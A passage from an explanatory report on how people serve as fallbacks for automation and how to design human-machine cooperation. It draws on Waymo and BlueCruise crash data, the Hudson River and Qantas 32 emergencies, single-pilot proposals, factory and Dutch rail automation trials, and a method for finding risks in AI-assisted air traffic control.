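The table sets the human rate per mile at 100 in each row. Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The largest difference was in crashes where a vehicle ran into the one ahead, as happened in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

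The 40% difference in how often the cars were hit from behind is harder to explain, because that depends mostly on the driver behind. Waymo's cars may brake more gently, giving drivers behind them more time to react. But part of the difference could also come from when and on which roads the cars operate, or from how Teoh and colleagues classified the incidents. If so, the same factors would affect the overall figure.

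The potential errors could favour either Waymo or human drivers. If the researchers were too ready to dismiss incidents as minor, Waymo's rate is too low. But the human rate is probably also too low, because people don't report every crash they should. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without emergency braking, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. Most police-reportable crashes are not fatal, so a 68% reduction in them doesn't imply the same reduction in deaths.

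None of this seems likely to remove so large a difference, but Teoh and colleagues stress that the result covers only Waymo's driverless cars, so it isn't evidence that other companies' cars are safe. In October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis were speeding in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). NHTSA has also been investigating Waymo's cars, which may still have particular faults despite a low average crash rate.

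### The people a driverless car still needs

Waymo removed the driver but kept people who can help from a distance. When a car encounters something ambiguous, such as a lane that may be closed, it can send a question and its camera views to a remote worker, who might confirm that the lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The worker doesn't steer or brake, and the car's software decides whether the suggestion is safe to follow. If the answer is slow, the car can usually wait.

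The worker's job is much easier than a Level 2 driver's. The worker answers a specific question, hasn't spent the previous hour watching an uneventful road, and doesn't have to prevent a collision within two seconds. Each worker can also serve many cars, which makes the arrangement affordable but creates a different weakness.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But in some cases the cars sent a request for a remote worker to confirm what they should do. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and cars stood still in junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service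 until the next day.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a city has 800 driverless cars, each car sends a request for help once every two hours, and a worker needs 30 seconds to answer. That makes 400 requests an hour, or 200 minutes of work, which ten workers can easily handle. If a power cut makes each car send six requests an hour, the total rises to 4,800, and the same ten workers can answer only 1,200 of them. The company would need 40 workers, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

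Planning for the average number of questions doesn't work when one event affects every car. The stopped cars obstructed traffic, and in a larger emergency they could have delayed fire engines and ambulances, though a stationary taxi at a city junction is usually less dangerous than an unwatched car travelling at 72 mph. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out, which moves more of the fallback role from people to software.

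### Can the two records be compared?

The available figures for Waymo's 68% and the BlueCruise crashes are not directly comparable, so comparing them can't show that drivers make poor fallbacks or that companies should remove them.

By the time of the Wall Street Journal's report, Ford had reported three fatal crashes in which its automated driving technology may have been on, and had counted more than half a billion miles of hands-free driving. The rate was therefore at most about 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly half the US average for all roads. (Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that the total has since passed a billion miles.) The low rate doesn't show that BlueCruise prevented any crashes, because hands-free BlueCruise works only on motorways, which have far fewer fatal crashes per mile than other roads, and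 its users drive fairly new cars.

Crash counts are also unreliable, and a manufacturer that collects less information can appear safer. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports to NHTSA, largely because its cars transmit crash data automatically.

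A fairer test compares similar cars with and without partial automation. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study that did this for older Nissan and BMW models. Cars with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. Newer systems may do better, but the study supports the NTSB's view that partial automation is mainly a convenience. Automatic emergency braking, which doesn't require the driver to supervise anything, has better evidence of safety benefits.

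Waymo's record shows that a company can remove the driver and have fewer crashes in the places where it operates, but not that removing the driver was the reason. Waymo's cars also have more sensors and a limited service area, and the company maintains them and monitors the fleet. Without drivers, the two Fords would still have hit the same stationary vehicles. The crashes show the danger of giving a person sole responsibility for a hazard while making it easy for that person to stop looking.

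The crash reports also leave out almost every time the fallback worked, because no one has to report a driver noticing a stopped car and braking. Drivers may do this many times for every crash, but no one can say how much safety drivers contribute until somebody counts those occasions.

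## What do people contribute in situations nobody planned for?

Most successful interventions go unreported, but investigators have examined a few in aviation as closely as any disaster, because the aircraft were seriously damaged even though everyone survived.

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320 carrying 155 people, flew into a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at 2,818 feet, and the captain landed on the Hudson River (National Transportation Safety Board, 2010). On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one of the engines of Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people, as the aircraft climbed away from Singapore. The debris damaged the left wing and many of the aircraft's systems, but the crew returned and landed safely (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, *In-flight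 uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia*, 2013).

### What the two crews did

Both crews noticed that their procedures did not fit the situation. On flight 1549, the first officer read out the speed needed to restart the engines, 300 knots, and added "we don't have that". The aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the bird strike. On the Qantas flight, a screen listed faults and the procedure for each one. The crew worked through them but declined to transfer any more fuel between tanks because they were unsure that the fuel system was intact. One pilot went into the cabin to look. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out that the tail camera view on the entertainment screens showed fuel leaking from the wing.

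They also changed their goal. The captain of flight 1549 first told air traffic control that he was turning back to LaGuardia. Within a minute of the bird strike, he said they might end up in the Hudson. He briefly considered an airport in New Jersey, then committed to the river, giving up on saving the aircraft in order to save the people. In later simulations, the aircraft could reach a runway only if the pilot turned towards it immediately. When investigators allowed 35 seconds for the crew to understand the problem and decide, the attempt to return to LaGuardia failed. By contrast, the Qantas crew had a controllable aircraft and plenty of fuel, so they decided against an immediate landing and circled near the airport while they worked out what was broken.

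The crews improvised mostly by using ordinary equipment in an unusual order or combination. About ten seconds after the bird strike, the captain of flight 1549 started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity. The crew never reached that step in the checklist. Starting it early kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which includes protection against a stall. On the Qantas flight, the captain set two of the three remaining engines to equal thrust and controlled the speed with the third. The landing software initially gave no result, partly because it added a safety margin for each of nine failed systems. The crew tried again with the aircraft's actual weight, and the software calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres of runway left. They tested how the aircraft handled before the approach, and again each time they changed its configuration.

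Both crews also called on other people. The controller offered flight 1549 one runway after another, and the captain asked his first officer, "got any ideas?", who replied, "Actually not." In Singapore, firefighters covered the Qantas aircraft's leaking fuel with foam while its brakes were dangerously hot and one engine would not shut down. Their help allowed the crew to let passengers leave by stairs through a single door, which the crew judged safer than an emergency evacuation.

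### What made success possible

| | US Airways 1549 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the failure to landing | About 3½ minutes | About 1¾ hours |
| Pilots in the cockpit | 2 | 5 |
| Written procedures | One checklist, meant for failures above 20,000 feet; the crew completed about a third | Many separate procedures, which took about 50 minutes |
| Equipment that still worked | Flight controls, hydraulics and stall protection | Three engines with reduced functions, the autopilot and most flight controls |

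The Qantas flight had an unusually large crew of five pilots: the usual captain and first officer, a relief pilot, a senior captain training to assess other pilots, and another supervising him. The ATSB thought that two pilots would probably have responded in much the same way, though they might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks. Nobody can test that judgement, but it is consistent with the crew having had time to spare.

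The crew of flight 1549 had almost no time, so they depended more on practice. The two pilots had never flown together before that four-day trip, but when the captain called for the checklist, the first officer already had it out. Both credited their airline's teamwork training. It had prepared them much less for landing on water, and the NTSB criticised the whole industry for this.

Their performance had limits. In the last 200 feet, the captain was flying 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed pilots would normally select. Ground-proximity alerts suppressed the low-speed warning, and the NTSB attributed his difficulty maintaining speed partly to stress and excessive workload. The aircraft was descending at 12.5 feet per second when it hit the water, more than three times the rate designers had assumed, and the rear fuselage broke open.

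The NTSB also attributed the success mostly to "a series of fortuitous circumstances". The weather was clear, the water was calm, and the aircraft happened to carry rafts that the route did not require. Passenger ferries were close by and, according to NTSB investigators, rescued everyone within 20 minutes. With the same decisions, many passengers could have died on a rough sea at night.

### Work as planned and work as done

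Few pilots ever face an emergency like these. Researchers in resilience engineering, a field that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped found, argue that the same abilities matter on ordinary days. They study how a system adjusts to keep working under both expected and unexpected conditions. Hollnagel distinguishes "work as imagined", the job that procedures and designers describe, from "work as done". In his view, things usually go right because people adjust their work to the conditions they find, and managers who study only failures never learn how people do this.

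Major US airports publish arrival routes that specify where an aircraft should be and at what height. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), describes an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 airports. Only 12.4% stayed within 300 feet of every height restriction and within a mile of the route. The flight tracks do not record why the others deviated, though some crews were probably avoiding storms. The figure therefore shows that the work differs from the plan, but not that the pilots improved on the plan.

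Better evidence comes from trained observers who sit in the cockpit on normal flights. PARC/CAST, a joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry, obtained results from 9,155 such flights for a 2013 report. Crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights and with bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally entered it into the flight computer. The group concluded that pilots often reduce risks and that the aviation system is "designed to rely on that mitigation". For example, some holding patterns stored in aircraft databases are wrong, and the system depends on pilots to check them.

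Aviation differs from the technology-centred factories that Trentesaux and Millot criticise because pilots are part of normal operations and so get regular practice with small problems. But designers can still come to depend on adjustments they have never examined. If they automate a task from its written procedure, they may remove the checking and adapting that made the procedure work.

### Do people's adjustments really keep systems safe?

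Flights 1549 and 32 are well known because their crews succeeded, and counting only such cases would make pilots look almost infallible. A fair sample of unexpected failures would also include Air France 447, where the crew kept raising the nose of a stalled aircraft.

The NTSB report cites NASA research on voluntary reports of emergencies. Crews had handled over 86% of "textbook" emergencies (those with a good checklist) well, but only about 7% of the others. Voluntary reports are not a random sample, and crews may be more likely to report an emergency that went badly. Even so, a gap this large suggests that people do much better when someone has prepared a procedure in advance, and that they rarely improvise brilliantly.

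Adjustments can also be bad habits that usually turn out well. An approach is "unstabilised" if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high as it nears the runway, and airlines generally tell pilots to abandon such an approach and go around. In the cockpit observations, crews did so only 3% of the time. Of all unstabilised approaches, 87% ended in a normal landing and another 10% in a safe landing that was slightly off, such as a little long. A resilience engineer might see skilled judgement here, while an accident investigator might see a risk that crews had learned to tolerate. Good outcomes alone cannot settle which of them is right. The go-arounds had problems too, with 98% exceeding some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

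People cause accidents as well as prevent them. PARC/CAST found a manual handling error in more than 60% of the 26 accidents it reviewed, though it had chosen accidents that involved flight path control. Holbrook and colleagues quote a figure that human error plays some part in up to 80% of accidents, and note that advocates of automation use this figure to argue for removing pilots.

The equivalent figure for roads is 94%, from a 2015 NHTSA summary of 5,470 US crashes that investigators examined between 2005 and 2007. It is the estimated share of crashes in which they assigned the "critical reason" to a driver. NHTSA explained that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events, and that readers should not treat it as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. By this method, the BlueCruise crash in San Antonio would presumably count as driver error, even though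 Ford designed the car not to slow for a stopped vehicle at that speed.

Self-driving cars would eliminate the 94% of crashes attributed to driver error only if they avoided every one of those errors and made none of their own, a condition people often overlook when they cite the figure. The figure also leaves out what drivers do right. If people do nearly all the driving, they will make most of the last mistakes before a crash, however good they are at avoiding crashes.

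### How would anyone count prevented accidents?

The pilots' union ALPA has tried to estimate how often pilots deal with malfunctions for every accident that involves human error. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) starts from about 629,000 successful jet flights per accident between 2007 and 2016. If pilots deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights, they intervene about 126,000 times per accident. Human error supposedly contributes to 80% of accidents, so ALPA divides by 0.8 and gets more than 157,000 interventions for each of those accidents.

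The arithmetic is fine, but an intervention isn't necessarily a prevented accident. Many malfunctions are minor, and an aircraft with duplicate systems might have landed safely if the crew had done nothing. For each type of event, the number of prevented accidents is:

number of events × (chance of an accident without the person's action − chance with it)

Observers can count the events, and accident records give a rough idea of the last term. Nobody knows how likely an accident would be without the person's action. Suppose crews meet 200,000 malfunctions in a million flights. If one in 1,000 would lead to an accident without the crew's action, crews prevent about 200 accidents. If it is one in 100,000, they prevent about two, which is close to the number that actually happen in a million flights at ALPA's rate. A full account would also subtract the accidents that people cause.

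It is also unclear what "without the person" should mean. Today's airliners need pilots, so imagining one with an empty cockpit makes pilots look indispensable. For a designer, the relevant comparison is between pilots and the automation that would replace them, which may not exist yet.

Holbrook and colleagues interviewed pilots and controllers about how they anticipate trouble, then looked for the same behaviour in flight recordings. They scored signs that an aircraft would be going too fast at 1,000 feet, and found flights in which the pilot acted early and avoided this. Pilots rarely report such actions because they regard them as part of the job. With enough recordings, researchers could narrow the uncertainty about what people contribute by comparing flights that had similar warning signs but different responses.

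Simulators allow a more direct test, since experimenters can give the same failure to different crews. Werfelman (2018) reports on a NASA study that did this with several crew arrangements, including a single pilot. NASA concluded that people's adaptability was instrumental in overcoming abnormal conditions, even when one pilot flew alone. Such a study can measure what a second pilot adds, but it is less informative about what pilots as a whole add, and it can cover only failures the experimenters thought of.

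### How to keep the capacity

Bainbridge proposed countering fading skill with regular manual control, which for pilots means flying by hand on ordinary flights. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a manual approach in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land much more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. The two groups also flew different types of aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

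Practising hand-flying alone may not preserve pilots' more important abilities. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still controlled the aircraft mostly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse at these tasks. Practice during routine flights should therefore include thinking ahead of the automation as well as handling the controls.

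Many airlines have moved towards greater use of automation. PARC/CAST heard that some prefer this because automation is more precise and reduces pilots' workload. Almost everyone it interviewed worried about pilots' manual flying skills, but few had direct evidence of a decline because airlines rarely collect it. One airline was adding a simulator session for all its pilots and encouraging them to fly by hand more often.

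Simulator training prepares pilots less well if they know what is coming. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 airline pilots on familiar emergencies, presented sometimes as in training and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded well to the versions they knew from training, but more slowly and less consistently to the unexpected ones. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman and colleagues, 2018) found that pilots who had trained with varied and unpredictable practice coped better with a new, surprising problem than those whose practice had been predictable. These studies are small and do not establish how long the benefit lasts, but they support the lesson of flight 447 that rehearsing a fault prepares pilots poorly for a real one.

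For failures that no exercise covers, PARC/CAST recommends teaching pilots responses that work in many situations, such as setting the nose position and engine power that will keep an aircraft flying safely when its sensors give wrong readings.

The capacity also depends on having spare staff. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that people in a crisis can need ten minutes to see what is happening, understand it and act correctly. An extra person can take over other tasks during that time, as the additional Qantas pilots did. A team that is fully occupied on a normal day has nobody to spare, which was the problem for Waymo's remote workers during the San Francisco power cut. Spare staff are also hard to keep because, according to Woods's "law of stretched systems", organisations tend to use any improvement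 to work faster or do more, so spare capacity soon becomes part of the normal schedule.

### What would be lost with fewer pilots?

Manufacturers have proposed removing some of that slack from long flights, where airlines carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest. One pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so airlines would need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this "extended minimum-crew operations" and treats flying with only one pilot on board as a separate, more ambitious idea.

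The proposal has a reasonable basis. Little usually happens during cruise. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, airliners in the 1950s also carried a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airlines removed all three as technology improved, and flying is now much safer. Airbus and Dassault approached EASA in 2017, and Airbus expected the technology to be ready on some aircraft by 2025.

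EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to test whether the cruise proposal could be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines two simulator experiments with interviews, a survey and earlier research. Under the proposal, the resting pilot would be away for 120 to 150 minutes. Current European guidance limits a pilot's nap in the seat to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully.

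When a failure cut one pilot's rest short, the pilots said they had trouble coming together as a crew. The resting pilot had just woken and had missed a long stretch of the flight, and the other had to explain the situation while dealing with it. Most participants in one experiment struggled to follow the rule that the woken pilot must wait before taking part. Several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic, especially if the woken pilot was the captain.

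Not all the results count against the idea. The experiments showed no effect of sleepiness on crews' performance after an interrupted rest, although earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. The researchers gave the crews no specific procedure for the handover briefing, so a good one might help. Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well the systems supporting the lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not provided details of them.

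AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports the overall conclusion that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. A regulator is right to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a safeguard, although this conclusion does not prove that the proposal is dangerous.

The known cases help to show how useful that safeguard is. Flights 1549 and 32 both had their emergencies during the climb, when the cruise proposal would still require two pilots. A single pilot on flight 1549 would have had to fly, talk to the controller and try to restart the engines within three and a half minutes. Flight 447 was in the cruise, with its captain resting. Under the proposal, one pilot would have been alone until a colleague returned, with nobody to question a mistake. But two pilots were in the cockpit that night and neither corrected the mistake,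 so having a second person makes a check possible but does not guarantee it.

Regulators have not moved closer to reduced crews since then. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA was working towards requirements for particular uses of AI in aviation, with demonstrations of cockpit systems in Cologne. Such systems might eventually supply the support that the 2025 study found missing, but rules for AI in the cockpit would not in themselves allow an airline to remove a pilot. Transport unions have joined a campaign to keep two pilots on every flight (ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*). The unions have an interest in protecting jobs as well as passengers, and manufacturers and airlines stand to save money from smaller crews.

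National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) describes a US policy of 28 September that ends permission for one pilot to fly certain small business jets certified for two. The FAA found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of comparable Citation jets that were also flown by one pilot but were certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. It had also found poor training and falsified records among those using the exemptions, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison doesn't show how much safer a second pilot would have made either group, but it fits the idea that a cockpit designed for two pilots is poorly suited to one.

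## How is a system designed for cooperation from the start?

A second pilot can catch a mistake only if they know what the first pilot is trying to do and can step in without making things worse. Researchers in human-machine cooperation study what an operator and a machine would each need to work together in this way. The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc, the engineer Patrick Millot and Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine developed the approach in France from the 1990s, with much of the early work on air traffic control. Trentesaux and Millot later proposed it as the alternative to the magic human.

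### What counts as cooperation?

*An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation* uses a definition from psychology. Two agents, human or machine, cooperate if each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and if each tries to detect such interference and deal with it. Interference needn't be hostile. For example, two cooks who need the same oven interfere with each other, and they cooperate if they notice in time and agree who goes first.

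By this definition, a machine can be very useful and still not cooperate. Suppose a driver moves out to pass a cyclist and the car's lane-keeping system steers back towards the middle of the lane. The system may follow a lane very well, so it has know-how, the ability to control its part of a process. But it lacks know-how-to-cooperate, the ability to work with a partner, because it cannot detect that the driver intends to leave the lane. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) describes know-how-to-cooperate as what allows an agent to build a model of its partner, identify common goals and make the partner's task easier. People need this ability too, since even a driver with 20 years of experience may not know when the lane-keeping system will give way.

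Each partner therefore needs information about the other, which a common work space provides. This can be a display, a sound or a force that the operator feels in the controls. It covers the state of the process as well as what each partner is doing and intends to do next. A turn signal can be a small part of this work space if the lane-keeping system uses it to detect that the driver is about to change lanes.

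*An attempt for generic concepts* adds that a cooperative support system needs a suitable organisation around it as well as the two kinds of know-how. Even partners who understand each other can get stuck if nobody has settled which of them decides.

### Sharing control and trading it

Flemisch and colleagues explain shared control with the example of two people carrying a table. Both influence its movement at the same time, and each can feel what the other is doing. If a small wagon replaces one of them, it helps with the weight but controls nothing. If a robot replaces the wagon and steers the table away from obstacles, the person and the robot share control. A third person who calls out "turn around" is cooperating with the carriers, but engineers would not usually call this shared control because that person has no physical influence on the table.

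When partners trade control, one does the task and then hands it to the other. Takeovers in cars and cockpits are trades, and they bring the difficulties that Bainbridge predicted for someone who has not been doing the work. Sharing control avoids some of these difficulties because the person never stops doing the task. But it also lets the two partners push in different directions, as the driver and the lane-keeping system did beside the cyclist. Flemisch and colleagues point out that control can be shared without enough cooperation.

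In 2003 Flemisch and other researchers at NASA proposed the horse and rider as a model for vehicle automation. With tight reins, the rider directs the horse closely. With loose reins, the horse finds its own way and avoids trees, while the rider still feels how it is moving and can tighten the reins again. Control can therefore shift gradually, without an alarm and a sudden handover. A car built on this principle might keep to its lane with a light force on the steering wheel and yield as the driver's grip became firmer. But the car must be able to detect obstacles, as the horse sees trees. BlueCruise drivers had loose reins even though the system could not reliably detect a stationary car at motorway speed.

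Flemisch and colleagues treat cooperativeness as a matter of degree. They list attributes that a machine can have more or less of, including sufficient ability, compatible goals, actions that each side can predict, a way to pass tasks back and forth, and a way to settle conflicts. This is realistic, but a manufacturer could call almost any product cooperative by this standard, and a design team needs something more specific to check.

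### Three levels of decision

Separating decisions into levels by their time horizon makes the method more specific. Flemisch and colleagues apply three levels to the table, and Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues apply the same three to their factory cell, where shuttles carry products between robots.

| Level | Moving a table | The factory cell |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Why it should move, and where to | Managers set the products, the quantities and the energy criteria |
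| Tactical | Which way round it goes, and who goes first | A supervisor plans the order of products and responds to disturbances |
| Operational | Lifting, balancing and steering | Shuttles choose robots, and robots carry out the operations |

Partners may cooperate well at one level and badly at another. For example, a driver can accept the navigation system's route but resist the car's steering. Flemisch and colleagues add a fourth layer for communication about the cooperation itself. One co-pilot's statement on flight 447, "I have the controls", belongs to this layer. It established who was flying but didn't convey what either pilot thought was happening.

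A design project begins with an analysis of the work. Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues used cognitive work analysis, a method from the engineer Jens Rasmussen that Kim Vicente later codified. It maps a system's purposes, measures of success, functions and equipment, and the constraints that link them. It leaves operators some freedom when something unexpected happens, because it does not prescribe one correct way to do the job. The team then assigns each function to people, machines or both.

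Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues completed three of the method's five stages. They skipped the ones on strategies and workers' competences because nobody had yet worked with the system. They later judged that the analysis had been too vague about how the partners would interact, and recommended starting from the other end. A team would first list the know-how and know-how-to-cooperate of every partner and only then decide which functions to share or trade. With one supervisor and three kinds of machine (shuttles, fixed robots and mobile robots that deliver parts), this requires six grids, one for each pair. The grid for the supervisor and the shuttles might look like this:

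| | Supervisor | Shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Can foresee a bottleneck and weigh energy against deadlines, but has little time to steer each shuttle | React at once to nearby robots, but take no account of the cell's total energy use |
| Knowledge of the other | Sees where each shuttle is, but not when it will arrive | Register a new order, but not the reason for it |
| Dealing with interference | Can influence or overrule a shuttle | Cannot object or propose an alternative |

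Most of the gaps are in the lower two rows. The shuttles have useful know-how but almost no know-how-to-cooperate, so the supervisor has to do all the cooperating. A list of what the supervisor and the shuttles each do better would not show this.

Next, the design team chooses who decides at each level and how much to automate each stage of a decision. These choices need not be permanent. *Cooperation* describes four levels of cooperation for a search-and-rescue team of one person, two robots and an assistant program, though only as a proof of concept. Finally, the design team tests the design with users and goes back to whichever step the results call into question. *Human-Cyber-Physical System Integration (HSI) in Industry 4.0* treats analysis, design and evaluation as a repeated cycle for this reason.

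### When the shuttles cannot solve the problem

The robots attract shuttles with digital signals called "potential fields". These signals let the cell react quickly but don't guarantee that it meets its production target, even on a normal day, and disturbances can worsen its performance.

In the test, the energy limit drops to 65% of its normal value shortly before robot W3 breaks down and leaves W4 to do operation 5 alone. A type L product needs operation 5 twice, so it occupies W4 for 40 seconds, while a type T or I product occupies it for 20 seconds.

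W4 also attracts shuttles that need operation 4, which W2 and W6 can do as well. Sending those shuttles to W6 relieves the bottleneck, but each operation then uses 450 units of energy instead of 300, and this happens when the limit is lowest. A shuttle that follows the strongest signal cannot make this trade-off, so someone has to decide whether finishing on time is worth the extra energy.

To help with that decision, the supervisor can see each robot's recent record and how the products' demands compare with the robots' remaining capacity.

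The supervisor can redirect shuttles indirectly, with a slider that weakens or strengthens a robot's signal, or directly, with a button that sends one shuttle to a particular robot and overrules its choice. The slider influences many shuttles but leaves each of them to choose. *Cooperation models between humans and artificial self-organizing systems* proposes indirect control, in which people steer such a system through parameters and incentives. Indirect control requires less attention per shuttle, but its effects are harder to predict without a simulation.

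### What the factory experiments found

*Human-machine cooperation to design Intelligent Manufacturing Systems* reports that an assistance system based on these principles improved overall performance and acceptability. In 2017 Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues published experiments with an assistance system for a self-organising factory, and also saw advantages in the approach. They called these first results "encouraging", which is fair for an early test by the people who designed the system.

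The later test with 23 students showed no significant gain in production, partly because operational tasks left them little time for the tactical level, where the aids would have helped. Habib, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues (2021) therefore asked whether dividing the work between people would help, in *From Human-Human to Human-Machine Cooperation in Manufacturing 4.0*.

Habib and colleagues compared 47 students in ten-minute tests. Of these, 23 worked alone, planning production and supplying the robots with parts. The other 24 worked in teams, where one student managed production, another managed the supplies, and a third watched and wrote down remarks. The researchers had predicted that the teams would do better, need less effort and cooperate better with the machines.

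The teams finished slightly more products on average and used less energy, but neither difference was significant. Overall workload didn't differ significantly either. Students in teams tended to feel less time pressure (p = 0.07), and they felt significantly more in control of the shuttles (p = 0.049). Physical demand also differed significantly, but the paper's results section reports it as higher in teams, while the abstract reports it as lower.

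The result on control is weak evidence. Habib and colleagues asked many questions, and about one in 20 independent questions would reach p < 0.05 by chance. If every team had three members, there were only eight teams. The students who worked alone also seem to be the same 23 as in the earlier study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The gain in production may not be real either, and a factory would have to pay at least one extra person to try for it.

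The students who scored highest and used the simulation most also reported more mental demand and frustration. This suggests that a tool for cooperation can add to an operator's work even when the operator uses it well. These students were also more likely to play video games frequently, and the results don't show that the simulation caused the strain or the high scores.

### Automatic trains in the Netherlands

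Professional operators have since tested a system in which several people must cooperate with automation. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for Europe's Rail, an EU research partnership. The trains had the second of four grades of automation, in which they drive themselves between stations while a driver supervises and takes over if necessary.

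The simulation covered the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, through Schiphol Airport station. Seven train drivers, 13 traffic controllers and 6 network controllers took part over seven days. Traffic controllers set routes and deal with incidents, while network controllers replan and cancel trains. Participants first worked with ordinary trains and then with automatic ones. In one scenario, several trains ran 6 to 10 minutes late. In the other, police held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed elsewhere. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

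| Mean workload | Delays, ordinary trains | Delays, automatic trains | Disruption, ordinary trains | Disruption, automatic trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Automation increased workload significantly in the delay scenario but not in the disruption scenario. Participants' trust in automation fell slightly over the day, from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale. The true increase in workload may be larger, because participants already knew both scenarios when they worked with automatic trains, which should have made the work easier. However, the simulator had faults, and many controllers did not know the area. The system also lacked software to detect and resolve conflicts between trains, which a finished version might include.

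According to the controllers, the increase arose because automation moved the task of handling small delays from traffic controllers to network controllers. At present, a traffic controller deals with a small delay locally and leaves the planned times alone. An automatic train takes its instructions from the planned times, so a network controller has to change the plan itself. This shift is interference between agents in Hoc's sense, and neither the software nor the procedures gave the controllers a good way to deal with it. They did not consider the system acceptable for operational use.

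A comparison of only the train and driver would have missed this. The drivers' workload hardly changed, and they had different complaints. Some wanted the display to show what the train was about to do, such as when it would brake, because they could still be blamed for its errors. The European specification for the display does not include enough of this information for the Dutch system, in which the driver remains responsible.

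Dressler and colleagues see two ways forward. Engineers could adapt the traffic software to the current Dutch roles, or the railway could redefine the roles to match the software. The second option becomes technology-centred if the railway changes people's jobs without checking whether they can do the new ones.

The researchers also asked participants to choose and rank the ten most important of 15 conditions for a successful transition. Among the 22 who gave usable answers, user involvement in development came second, behind a system that works well and ahead of training. The five drivers ranked it fifth. In a review of 14 papers on similar changes in transport, involving those affected was the most frequently reported aid to success, appearing in 43% of the papers. Both findings show that operators and researchers value involvement, but neither measures how much it improves the outcome.

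### Looking for failures before there is a system

A simulation with 26 professionals needs a working prototype. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method that needs only a description of the planned system. "Left shifting" means moving an activity to an earlier point on the project's timeline. The method has five steps:

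1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, each as a loop of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
2. Mark every point where information or an instruction passes between them.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures for each of these points.
4. Rewrite each relevant failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace it back to its causes and forward to its effects.

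Questions about the operator and the machine guide the third step. The team asks whether the operator will use the output as the designers intended, use it wrongly, abuse it or ignore it. It also asks how accurate the machine's output is, whether the errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. Finally, it asks how the machine deals with uncertainty and what happens at the edge of the conditions the machine was built for.

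Larwood and colleagues analyse an imaginary AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a high workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The AI would recommend where to fit such an aircraft into the queue. It could fail, for example, because the recommended order keeps changing or because the controller can't understand it in time.

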